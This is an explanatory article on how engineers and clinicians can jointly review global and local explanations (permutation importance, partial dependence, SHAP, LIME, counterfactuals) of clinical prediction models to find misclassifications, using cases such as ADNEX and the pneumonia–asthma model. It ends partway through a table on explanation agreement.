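# Finding misclassifications in clinical models by having engineers and clinicians review global and local explanations together

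## Wrong predictions, failure modes and what accuracy figures leave out

A clinical classifier is a computer model that uses recorded facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, to assign the patient to a class, such as diseased or healthy, or likely or unlikely to return to hospital within 90 days. Developers usually build these models by machine learning, in which a program fits its rule to past patients whose diagnosis or outcome, called the reference label, is already on file. The developers then run the model on a test set of other patients with known labels and count how often its predictions match the labels.

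A clinical model can have good accuracy figures and still be wrong about particular patients, or right about them for reasons that won't hold at another hospital. One proposed remedy is joint review, in which engineers and clinicians go through the model's explanations and individual cases together, look for anything that makes no medical sense, and record what they decide to do about it. Whether this finds wrong predictions that the usual figures miss has to be tested, and the test requires being clear about what those figures measure.

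### From a probability to a class

Most classifiers first compute a probability, then class patients at or above a decision threshold as high risk and everyone else as low risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the common measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour (true positives) and 164 had a benign one (false positives). Of the 316 women classed as low risk, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives) and 20 had a malignant one (false negatives).

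| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the disease whom the model puts at high risk | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease whom the model puts at low risk | 296 of 460, or 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of high-risk patients who have the disease | 414 of 578, or 72% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of low-risk patients who do not have it | 296 of 316, or 94% |
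| Accuracy | Share of all patients whom the model puts in the right class | 710 of 894, or 79% |
| AUC | Chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a random patient without it | 0.91 (no threshold needed) |

Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight, but clinicians treat a missed cancer as worse. A surgeon who sets the threshold for operating at 10% risk accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated. If another model produced only 100 false positives on the same women but missed 60 cancers, its accuracy would be higher, at 82%, even though it missed three times as many cancers.

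Net benefit takes the weights into account. With N patients and a threshold t, it equals TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. ADNEX scores 0.44. Extensive surgery for every woman would score 0.43 and the imaginary rival 0.41, so using the rival would be worse than using no model, even though it is more accurate than ADNEX.

Rare outcomes make accuracy still less informative. Burns, Cushing and colleagues (2024) point out in *Supporting long-term condition management* that if 95% of patients do not have the outcome, a program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but clinically worthless. AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, but for the same reason it does not measure whether the probabilities are right. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but even a woman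 at extreme risk would fall below the threshold. The real ADNEX also underestimated risk, though less severely, and the test data contained 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. The guidance therefore recommends that developers report AUC together with a calibration plot (predicted against observed risk), a measure such as net benefit, and the spread of probabilities in patients with and without the disease. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps that advice.

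All of these measures treat the reference label as the truth, but labels can be wrong. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, treats the instability of labels as a central difficulty in classifying plasma cells from bone marrow, a task in the diagnosis of multiple myeloma. In a public collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 60% of the images in which a radiologist saw degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal", according to Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. If a model flagged the other 40% as abnormal, those correct predictions would be counted as errors. Some of the apparent errors that a review team finds in a test set will be labelling errors like these, and it takes a clinician to recognise them.

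### Misclassifications, failure modes and right answers for wrong reasons

A misclassification is a single prediction that puts a patient in the wrong class, judged against the reference label. Each of the 20 missed cancers in the ADNEX data is a misclassification. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong repeatedly under certain conditions, such as whenever a scan comes from a particular machine. An isolated misclassification may occur only because the problem is hard, since no test separates all patients perfectly, but a failure mode will keep producing the same mistake and is something engineers can try to repair.

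Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for investigating such faults in *The medical algorithmic audit*. They also count a correct output as an algorithmic error if the model reached it by a clearly flawed route. One of their examples is a skin-cancer model that responds to the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predict cancer in the training data because a doctor was already worried, but the correlation is spurious because they have no dependable link to the disease. The model is right on a marked melanoma but may well be wrong on an unmarked one, where its help would be most useful.

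Liu and colleagues use the wider definition because a correct answer reached in a flawed way signals a high risk of future mistakes, so they think it deserves about the same caution as a wrong output. That seems right for a model that will be used on thousands of other patients, even if one could argue that a correctly diagnosed patient has suffered no error. Comparing predictions with labels can't find these cases, because the two agree. Someone has to look at how the model arrived at its answer, or change the input and see what happens.

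Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested general-purpose AI models on 175 multiple-choice questions from a medical journal. They chose questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the accompanying image, then removed the image. Guessing would give a score of 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 37.7%, compared with 66.3% when it had the image. When the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to 20%, which suggests that it had been using the familiar set of options to find the answer. It may also have memorized some of the questions, since many are available online. These are exam questions, and a hospital model that reads blood results has no answer options to exploit. But the experiment measured how often a model could answer correctly without the evidence it was supposed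 to use, which an accuracy score alone does not show.

Asking the model again also does little to help. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of language models in clinical decision support, warns that a model that always returns the same answer may be relying on the same shortcut each time, and that two models can agree on a diagnosis while sharing little of their reasoning.

### How a subgroup disappears into an average

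Some failure modes go unnoticed because nobody has labelled the patients they affect. Suppose 100 patients have a disease. Eighty have its common form, and the model finds all of them. Twenty have a rare form, and the model finds 10. Overall sensitivity is 90%, but sensitivity for the rare form is only 50%.

Overall sensitivity is the average of the sensitivities in each subgroup, weighted by each subgroup's share of the diseased patients, here 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. The smaller the subgroup, the less its failures lower the total. If the rare form made up 5% of cases instead of 20%, overall sensitivity would be 97.5%, but the model would still miss half of the patients with that form. Accuracy obscures these misses further because it also counts healthy people. If the test set contained the original 100 patients and 900 healthy people, 855 of whom the model correctly cleared, accuracy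 would be 94.5%. Detecting the missed rare cases as well would raise it by only one percentage point, to 95.5%.

A model can have a good overall score but perform poorly in an unlabelled subgroup, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named hidden stratification. They attribute it to coarse medical labels. For example, "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, and central and peripheral ones, so a test set that records only "lung cancer" can't be used to score them separately. They measured performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They also note that serious disease tends to be less common than mild disease, so a subgroup too small to affect the average much may contain the patients whom a wrong prediction would harm most.

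Fairness audits routinely break results down by whatever the hospital recorded, typically age, sex, ethnicity and site. This is worth doing, but it cannot find a subgroup that no column in the database describes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this point about differences in the image signal that clinical records do not capture, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes more generally that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the information developers have. A radiologist who looks through the missed cases might notice what they have in common, and that possibility is a large part of the argument for involving clinicians.

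Poor results in small subgroups can also be misleading. If a model detects 10 of 20 cases, that is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between roughly 27% and 73%, and a team that checks enough subgroups will find one with poor results by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads to be confirmed in a large enough sample.

### Errors after the label is known, and errors before

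Discussions of "finding misclassifications" often conflate two tasks. In one, retrospective error analysis, the team already has the labels, so it knows which 20 women ADNEX missed and can pull their records to look for what they share. This can reveal failure modes, but it comes too late to help those women.

In the other task, the clinician has to decide whether the model's result for a new patient looks wrong before anyone knows the true outcome. Only this second kind of detection protects the current patient, and it is much harder than the first. Sensitivity and specificity are of limited use here because, as Van Calster and colleagues stress, both start from the outcome, which is unknown when the model makes its prediction. Predictive values at least start from the model's result, which the clinician has. Of the 316 women in ADNEX's low-risk class, 20 (about 6%) turned out to have cancer,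 but that figure does not show whether a new patient in that class has it.

Labels remain scarce once a model is in use. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that labels are expensive, often need a human expert, and do not exist yet when a model predicts a future event. For example, a prediction of death within 14 days has no label on the first day. Hospitals can fall back on adverse event reports and staff feedback, but these are weak substitutes, and they omit errors that nobody noticed. Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that needs no labels and raises an alarm when a model's performance on a batch of incoming patients has probably deteriorated. The alarm is useful, but it applies to the model as a whole and does not identify the patients whose results are wrong.

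Error analysis can help new patients only if staff can recognise the affected patients before the model runs. For example, if the team learns that a model fails in people with a certain bone deformity, and staff can identify the deformity beforehand, the hospital can assess those people another way. Otherwise, the hospital knows that the failure mode exists but can't tell which current patients it affects.

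### The claim to be tested

Joint review uses global explanations, which describe how a model uses its inputs across a whole set of patients, and local explanations, which describe why it gave one patient a particular result. Burns and colleagues, who developed models for patients with chronic lung disease in Glasgow, recommend sessions in which data scientists show clinicians both kinds before a model goes into use. The clinicians judge whether the model's behaviour is biologically plausible, and the group looks for inputs that relate to the outcome in unexpected ways.

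It is easy to see why this might work. For the claim that it catches wrong predictions which accuracy figures miss, three premises have to hold:

1. The explanation shows the fault.
2. The reviewers recognise it.
3. They find something that cheaper checks would not.

The first premise depends partly on fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. An inaccurate explanation can make a sound model look suspect or a faulty one look sensible. Even an accurate explanation may miss a fault that lies in something it does not represent. Liu and colleagues consider explanation tools very useful for exploring errors but weak evidence of risk on their own.

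Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concede that an auditor may not spot the pattern in a model's errors, even with the labels available. Errors are harder to spot with a new patient, because the reviewer sees the model's answer along with its explanation. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, cite evidence that incorrect predictions can mislead even expert readers.

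Joint review needs to be compared with automated checks, because clinicians' time is expensive and software can already find some of the errors. A simple clustering program, which groups cases that the model represents similarly, recovered one of the subgroups that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had first found by hand, though it did little on another dataset. For single patients, a hospital can refer every case in which the model assigns a low probability to its own answer. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine ways of scoring a model's confidence on six sets of medical images, and none of the more elaborate ones consistently beat that simple rule. They also concluded that detecting a model's errors is far from a solved problem, so human review may still add something. To show that it does, a study would have to compare the errors that reviewers catch with those that the simple rule flags in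 the same patients.

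## Global explanations and the check on a model's overall logic

A joint review usually starts with the model as a whole, because studying single results is of little use if the model depends on something irrelevant. *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Güzey, Uçar and colleagues, 2022) makes this check the first step of its method and suggests withdrawing a model that fails it. The two common tools are a ranking of the inputs by how much the model depends on them, and a curve for each input showing how the prediction changes with it.

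### Ranking the inputs

To compute permutation importance, engineers scramble one input and measure how much worse the model performs:

1. Run the model on patients with known labels and record its error, E₀.
2. Shuffle the values of input j among the patients and leave every other input alone.
3. Run the same model again, without retraining it, and record the new error, Eⱼ.
4. Repeat the shuffle K times and average the increase in error.

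Importance of input j = (1/K) × Σₖ (Eⱼₖ − E₀)

If a model's error is 15% and shuffling creatinine results among patients raises it to 22%, creatinine has an importance of 7 percentage points. An importance near zero means the model performs about as well without that input, at least while it still has the others.

A second ranking starts from feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to one patient's prediction. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, are a widely used kind. If aᵢⱼ is the attribution of input j for patient i, the global score over n patients is the average size of the attribution, ignoring its sign:

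Score of input j = (1/n) × Σᵢ |aᵢⱼ|

Because the score averages attributions without their signs, an input that adds 0.2 to the risk of half the patients and subtracts 0.2 from the rest scores 0.2 instead of zero. Reviewers can't tell from the score whether a high value of the input raises or lowers risk. *Explaining Models and Predictions*, an online tutorial, instead uses a "beeswarm" plot, with one dot per patient, placed by attribution and coloured by the value of the input.

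The two rankings can disagree. Permutation importance requires labels and measures how much an input helps the model predict correctly, while attributions measure how far the input moves the prediction, whether or not that makes it more accurate. An input with large attributions but almost no permutation importance is worth a closer look, since the model may be responding to noise.

Reviewers also need to know which measure they are reading. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. Its members saw odds ratios, permutation importance and a measure specific to tree-based models, after a short tutorial on how to read them. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of the outcome change when an input increases by one unit, so its size depends on the unit. A ratio of 1.05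 per year of age looks negligible, but it is equivalent to about 1.63 per decade.

### Drawing the effect of an input

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as one input varies and the others keep their recorded values. To get one point on the curve, engineers set the input to the same value v for every patient, run the model on all of them and average the results. They then repeat this for other values of v. If f is the model and rᵢ stands for all the other inputs of patient i:

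PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

With three invented patients and a model that predicts the risk of death, the calculation for age looks like this:

| | Age set to 50 | Age set to 70 | Age set to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Patient B | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Patient C | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| Average (the plotted curve) | 10% | 15% | 35% |

For two inputs, engineers fix both at once:

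PD(v, w) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, w, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ leaves out both inputs. The result is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map, that shows reviewers whether the effect of one input depends on the other. Ten values of each input make 100 combinations, so a plot based on 1,000 patients takes 100,000 predictions.

The "causal relationship" that the tutorial lists among the advantages of these plots holds only within the model. Raising the recorded value changes the model's output as the curve shows, but a patient's risk may not change if the real quantity rises.

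### Models that serve as their own explanation

Both tools describe a model from the outside. Some models need no such description because people can read them directly. In a generalized additive model, each input has its own curve, and the prediction is the sum of the heights of those curves at the patient's values:

log odds of the outcome = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The constant β₀ sets the baseline, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)) converts the total to a probability. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted such a model to predict death from pneumonia. At a baseline risk of 10%, the log odds are about −2.2. The age curve subtracts 0.27 for patients under 50 and adds 0.35 at age 86, so with every other term at zero, the risks would be about 8% and 14%. The full set of curves is the global explanation, and it matches the model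 exactly because the model contains nothing else.

A plain additive model can't represent how one input's effect depends on another. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for pairs of inputs, each drawn as a heat map. Their pneumonia model has 46 inputs and so 1,035 possible pairs, of which the fitting procedure kept 10. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), so it was readable without being less accurate. Their second model, which predicts readmission to hospital, is harder to review because it has more than 4,000 terms, too many for a committee to read. Reviewers usually rank the terms and start with the largest, which leaves the small ones unread.

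### What reviewers look for

The easiest fault to recognise is an input that should not matter, such as the make of a scanner, near the top of the ranking. Recognising that a curve slopes in the wrong direction, or has a bump with no physiological reason, takes more medical knowledge.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a session of this kind. A physician had trained an additive model on the records of 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.865. On a video call with three researchers, the physician reviewed and edited the model's curves. The temperature curve was high at both ends, as it should be, but it had a peak near 96°F and a dip between 103 and 104°F. Nobody could explain why a child at 96°F would be in more danger than one at 95°F, so the physician removed the peak. The group suspected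 that the dip came from doctors waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, which would push some treatment outside the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that doctors would not think children in that range were healthier than they were.

The third fault is an input recorded only after the diagnosis. For example, a model meant to detect infection early might give most weight to antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the input is still blank when an early warning would help. The ranking still looks sensible and the curve slopes in the expected direction, because infected patients do get antibiotics. Reviewers therefore can't find this fault from the curve's shape and have to ask when the hospital records each value.

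### The pneumonia case

The standard example of a curve that runs the wrong way comes from a 1990s University of Pittsburgh project to identify pneumonia patients at such low risk of death that doctors could treat them at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) compared eight methods on 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. All the patients had been inpatients, so the researchers had to assume, as they openly stated, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that sent patients home at random would have avoided this assumption but been unethical.

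One of the eight methods produced if–then rules that anyone could read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tuned it until only about 1% of the patients it called low risk had died, the standard the clinicians had asked for. In the test set, 15 of the 1,521 patients it called low risk died. That is a good result, but all 1,521 had received hospital care.

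Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project who had trained a neural network on the same data, describes what happened next in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), though neither paper mentions it. One night, the rule-based system produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the chance of dying from pneumonia. The computer scientists could see that this was odd without any medical training, and they asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Asthmatic patients watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. That treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that classified them as low risk could therefore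 lead a hospital to send them home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

The engineers noticed the anomaly and the clinicians explained it. Measuring accuracy could not have exposed the problem, because asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set. The clinicians' explanation is informed opinion. Caruana and colleagues stated it as fact in 2015, but in Caruana's later account the doctors say "probably", and Wang and colleagues write only that researchers suspect it.

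The team decided not to use the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma effect, but the engineers could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the neural network for asthma too, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns nobody knew about. They inferred from the rules, which contained the asthma pattern, that the network contained it too. A partial dependence calculation, with asthma set to "yes" for everyone and then to "no", would have tested that directly.

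How much accuracy they gave up depended on the data. Cooper and colleagues found that all eight methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other on the 14,199 inpatients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) reported in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* that a neural network did best on a second group of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home.

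Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to the old inpatient data and found the asthma effect again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, two effects the original team had missed. They suspected the same cause and proposed to investigate before editing those terms. These findings support the original team's caution about the neural network and show that reading one model's rules had not been enough to find every such pattern in the data.

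Engineers can set the asthma curve to zero, which treats asthmatic patients as average, or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. However, they can't estimate the size of that increase from the data, which include no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. Caruana argues that deleting the asthma column wouldn't solve the problem, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs, and a retrained model could recover part of the effect from them. He recommends keeping inputs like asthma in the model, where people can see their effect and edit it.

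### Where averages and correlated inputs mislead

The asthma effect was visible because it ran in one direction for most patients. Suppose instead that a drug raises the predicted risk from 0.4 to 0.6 in women and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 in men, and that half the patients are women. The average prediction is 0.4 with or without the drug, so the partial dependence curve is flat and the drug seems irrelevant. A two-input plot of drug and sex would show the opposite effects, but someone would have to think of plotting that pair out of what may be a thousand. Permutation importance can hint at the problem. If the opposite effects are real, shuffling the drug column makes the predictions worse, so when an input ranks high but has a flat curve, it is worth looking for a second input that reverses its effect.

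Correlated inputs can make an important measurement look unimportant. Suppose a model takes three identical copies of one blood result, classes patients by majority vote among them, and is 90% accurate. If engineers shuffle one copy's values across patients, the other two still outvote it and accuracy stays at 90%, so each copy has an importance of zero. Shuffling all three together would reduce the model to guessing. Attribution methods instead divide the score among the copies. An input that scores 0.4 would rank above one that scores 0.3, but if the model spread the same weight over two copies of the first input, each would score 0.2 and rank below the second.

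Correlation between inputs also makes partial dependence less reliable. Changing one input while the others keep their recorded values can create impossible patients, such as a baby born at 24 weeks with the weight of one born at term. The model was not trained on such cases, but its predictions for them still go into the average. Accumulated local effects plots reduce this problem by measuring how the prediction changes over short intervals of an input, using only patients whose values fall within each interval. Güzey and colleagues dealt with correlation earlier, by removing inputs until the others explained no more than 60% of the variation in each one left (a variance inflation factor of 2.5). This makes the ranking easier to trust, but the model loses any information the removed inputs would have added.

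### Plausible curves and correct ones

A reviewer can find nothing odd in a model's curves even when the data are faulty. The pneumonia project was meant to make predictions at the time of admission, but Cooper and colleagues explain that the recorded values were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. No curve would reveal this fault. Low blood pressure raises the predicted risk, as any doctor would expect, even if the patient's pressure fell a day after the decision to admit. The database also recorded both normal and missing values as zero. In the additive model, the heart rate curve puts very slow and very fast rates at high risk, which is medically right, but 91% of patients have a recorded rate of zero and none has a rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues found this coding problem only because the middle of the curve looked strange.

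Clinicians can also find a reason for almost any shape. Predicted risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, though they add that the second could be an artefact. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) advises being suspicious of any jump at a round number, because human behaviour or policy almost always causes it. Wang and colleagues instead show an edit that replaces a pneumonia model's predictions between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual rise. If doctors do treat the very old differently, that edit removes a real pattern.

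An implausible curve may accurately describe how patients fared under the care they received. Güzey and colleagues attribute one such curve, in which higher oxygen saturation goes with more illness in preterm infants, to oxygen support. Such patterns improve test scores, so correcting them can lower a model's scores. Whether to correct them depends on how the model will be used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the asthma effect, while a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it.

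More data would resolve only some of these questions. Caruana and colleagues propose retraining on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. If it disappears, it was probably due to chance, but if it persists, the cause could be either age itself or the way hospitals treat people of that age. Separating those two would require records of each patient's treatment.

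## Local explanations and the check on a single patient

A model whose curves all look sensible can still give one patient the wrong result. Reviewers use a local explanation to judge a single result. Besides feature attribution, the two main kinds are example-based explanations, which show similar patients and their known outcomes, and counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the patient's record that would alter the result.

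### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In a clinical model, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for the patient and a baseline.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 with neither of two findings, 0.30 with finding A alone, 0.20 with finding B alone and 0.60 with both. The predicted risk for a patient with both is 0.50 above the baseline of 0.10. How much A adds depends on whether B is already present, so the method adds the findings in every possible order and averages each finding's contribution.

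| Order | Rise credited to A | Rise credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A receives 0.30 and B receives 0.20, which sum to the rise of 0.50. For a model with p inputs, the value of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ over S of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from a group of reference patients and averages the predictions. The baseline is then the average prediction for that group, so changing the group changes the explanation. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.60, the contributions must add up to +0.50 if the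 reference patients have an average predicted risk of 0.10, but to −0.10 if they are intensive care patients with an average predicted risk of 0.70.

Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so SHAP, the most widely used software for these calculations, usually uses shortcuts. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which investigates how much the results depend on these shortcuts, limits one version of the method to 1,024 sets per explanation and 100 reference cases. A second run with different reference cases may give different figures.

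The figures in the example show that the model puts this patient 0.50 above the baseline and that, on this way of dividing the rise, A accounts for more of it than B. Without A, the prediction would drop by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20, even though the method attributes only 0.30 to A. The 0.30 also doesn't apply to every patient, because A adds only 0.20 in someone without B. B alone adds 0.10, and the remaining 0.20 of the rise arises only when A and B occur together. The method splits that part equally between them, so a reader who sees only the final figures can't tell that the combination matters. The figures also don't show whether treating A would help the patient.

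LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, computes attributions differently. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. If LIME fits a straight-line formula to the four combinations of A and B with equal weights, it gives A 0.30 and B 0.20, the same as the Shapley values. If a copy with one finding removed counts half as much as the original, and the copy with neither counts a quarter, A gets 0.33 and B gets 0.23. The model predicts 0.60 for the patient, while the formula predicts 0.55 with equal weights and 0.58 with unequal weights. The gap between the model's prediction and the formula's is a simple check on fidelity, and reviewers should ask to see it.

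For images, the usual local explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the prediction. According to a 2026 review, *Explainable AI in healthcare*, researchers most often use Grad-CAM for medical images, while SHAP and LIME dominate in diagnosis. A heat map can show a radiologist that the model relied on something outside the relevant organ. It is less useful when the highlighted area is in the right place, because a bright patch over a lung could mean that the model responded to a tumour, a rib or a tube across the chest. Another recent review, *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis*, warns that untrained networks with random settings can produce maps that look much like those from trained ones.

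### Similar patients and smallest changes

An example-based explanation needs a rule for deciding which patients are similar. The simplest rule is to put the measurements on a common scale, add up the differences between the current patient and each past patient, and pick the past patients with the smallest totals. Engineers can also give some measurements more weight than others, as one system for preterm infants does. If the model calls a patient high risk but the most similar past patients all did well, the reviewer has a reason to recheck the prediction.

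If only a few similar past patients are shown, the fact that none had the outcome is weak evidence that this patient won't. If 30% of such patients have the outcome, five chosen at random would all be free of it about 17% of the time. Past outcomes also depend on the treatment those patients received. Asthmatic patients in the pneumonia data had better outcomes because of their treatment, which misled the model and would have falsely reassured a reviewer too.

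A counterfactual explanation starts from the decision threshold. Engineers search for a record x′ that is as close as possible to the patient's record x but falls on the other side:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to x′ receiving a different class

If the threshold in the example is 0.25, removing A changes the class because the prediction falls to 0.20, but removing B only lowers it to 0.30, which is still above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, removing either one changes the class, so the patient has two equally short counterfactuals. If the program prints only one, reviewers won't see the other. With real measurements, which counterfactual is shortest also depends on how engineers compare changes in different units, such as 10 points of blood pressure and one degree of temperature.

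*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The model put a patient in the top 5% of risk. The patient would have fallen below that level with a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, less supplementary oxygen and higher blood pressure. Their software looks for the fewest inputs it can replace with values from another patient's record. The explanation is easy to understand, but turning down the oxygen would lower the predicted risk and could harm the patient.

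### Checking one case

The most dependable use of a local explanation is to tell the reviewer which data to check. A review of a single case can go as follows:

1. Compare the inputs with the largest contributions with the patient's record, including their units and the times at which staff recorded them.
2. Find out which values were missing and what the software put in their place.
3. Look for important facts that the model never received, such as a recent operation mentioned only in the notes.
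4. Ask whether similar patients had the predicted outcome.

If a high potassium result accounts for most of a patient's predicted risk, the reviewer can check whether the blood sample was damaged, which can falsely raise the reading. If a counterfactual shows that a slightly lower potassium would change the predicted class, the test is worth repeating. Missing values are harder to spot, because the software may assign a contribution to a number that nobody measured.

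Fanizzi, Arezzo and colleagues (2024), in *An explainable machine learning model to solid adnexal masses diagnosis*, give local explanations of real misclassifications. Their model, developed on 110 patients with solid ovarian masses, classed a mass as malignant if its score was above 0.48. It misclassified one malignant tumour as benign. Weak blood flow, shadows on the ultrasound and the absence of fluid in the abdomen lowered the score. The patient's age of 80 and CA125 level of 3,975 increased it, but not enough. CA125 is a blood marker that is often raised in ovarian cancer, and the median in the study was about 61. Fanizzi and colleagues suggest that the high CA125 level, together with a score right at the cut-off, could have alerted a clinician.

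That is plausible, but they chose the case knowing the diagnosis. A clinician who read the blood results would have noticed a CA125 of 3,975 without any explanation, and a rule that refers borderline scores to a doctor would also have caught the case. They also didn't count how often an explanation would have raised the same doubts about a correct prediction.

Two of their other cases show how little the explanation can reveal, because a reviewer who accepted the first explanation would have had little reason to reject the second. In the first patient, very strong blood flow and the absence of shadows pushed the score towards cancer, while a low CA125 and the absence of abdominal fluid pushed it towards benign. The score was 0.71, and the patient had cancer. In the second, the same four inputs pushed in the same directions and the score was 0.62, but the tumour was benign.

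### Why a wrong prediction can look reasonable

The main objection to using attributions this way is that they describe the model, not the patient. An attribution can accurately show how the model reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right. An explanation can therefore look reasonable when the prediction is wrong, or odd when it is right.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, demonstrated the second half of this with simulated patients whose true causes of disease they had written into the program. In the simulation, smoking caused high blood pressure, which caused kidney disease. Age and diabetes also caused kidney disease, and doctors prescribed insulin to people with diabetes. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients and gave it smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin, but not diabetes. On 100,000 new patients,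 the model had an AUC of 0.80, and its probabilities were well calibrated.

The SHAP values looked wrong in three ways:

- Smoking had the least influence of the four inputs, because the model already had the high blood pressure that smoking causes.
- Older age lowered the predicted risk. Age and kidney disease both put people in hospital, so younger patients who were there were more likely to have kidney disease.
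- Insulin had the most influence, because it stood in for the missing diagnosis of diabetes.

A doctor who checked these explanations against medical knowledge might have rejected a model that worked well for hospital patients. Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model makes sense. An odd explanation can still matter, however. The doctors on the pneumonia project were right to object to the asthma effect, even though it also described past patients accurately. An odd explanation gives reviewers a reason to ask where the pattern comes from and whether it will still hold when the hospital acts on the prediction, but it is not evidence that the patient is in the wrong class.

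### Whether the explanation stays the same

If two methods explain the same prediction differently, a reviewer may accept or question the prediction depending on which method the hospital installed. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, measured how often methods disagree, using two datasets from Australian hospitals. One was used to predict whether adults on hospital wards would have a serious deterioration alert within eight hours, and the other to predict whether children would be readmitted within 30 days.

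The researchers trained a logistic regression, a model made of boosted decision trees and a neural network, and ran each algorithm five times to allow for randomness in training. They applied SHAP to the trees and the network, and a second method, deep Taylor decomposition, to the network alone. They measured the share of top inputs that two explanations had in common, the correlation between their full rankings and, for SHAP, how often an input pushed the prediction in the same direction. The results for individual patients were as follows:

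| Agreement | Deterioration in adults | Readmission of children |
|---|---|---|
| All methods name the same top input | 84% | 55% |
| All methods name the same top two, in any order | 20% | under 1% |
| Same direction in SHAP, top input | 99% | 97% |
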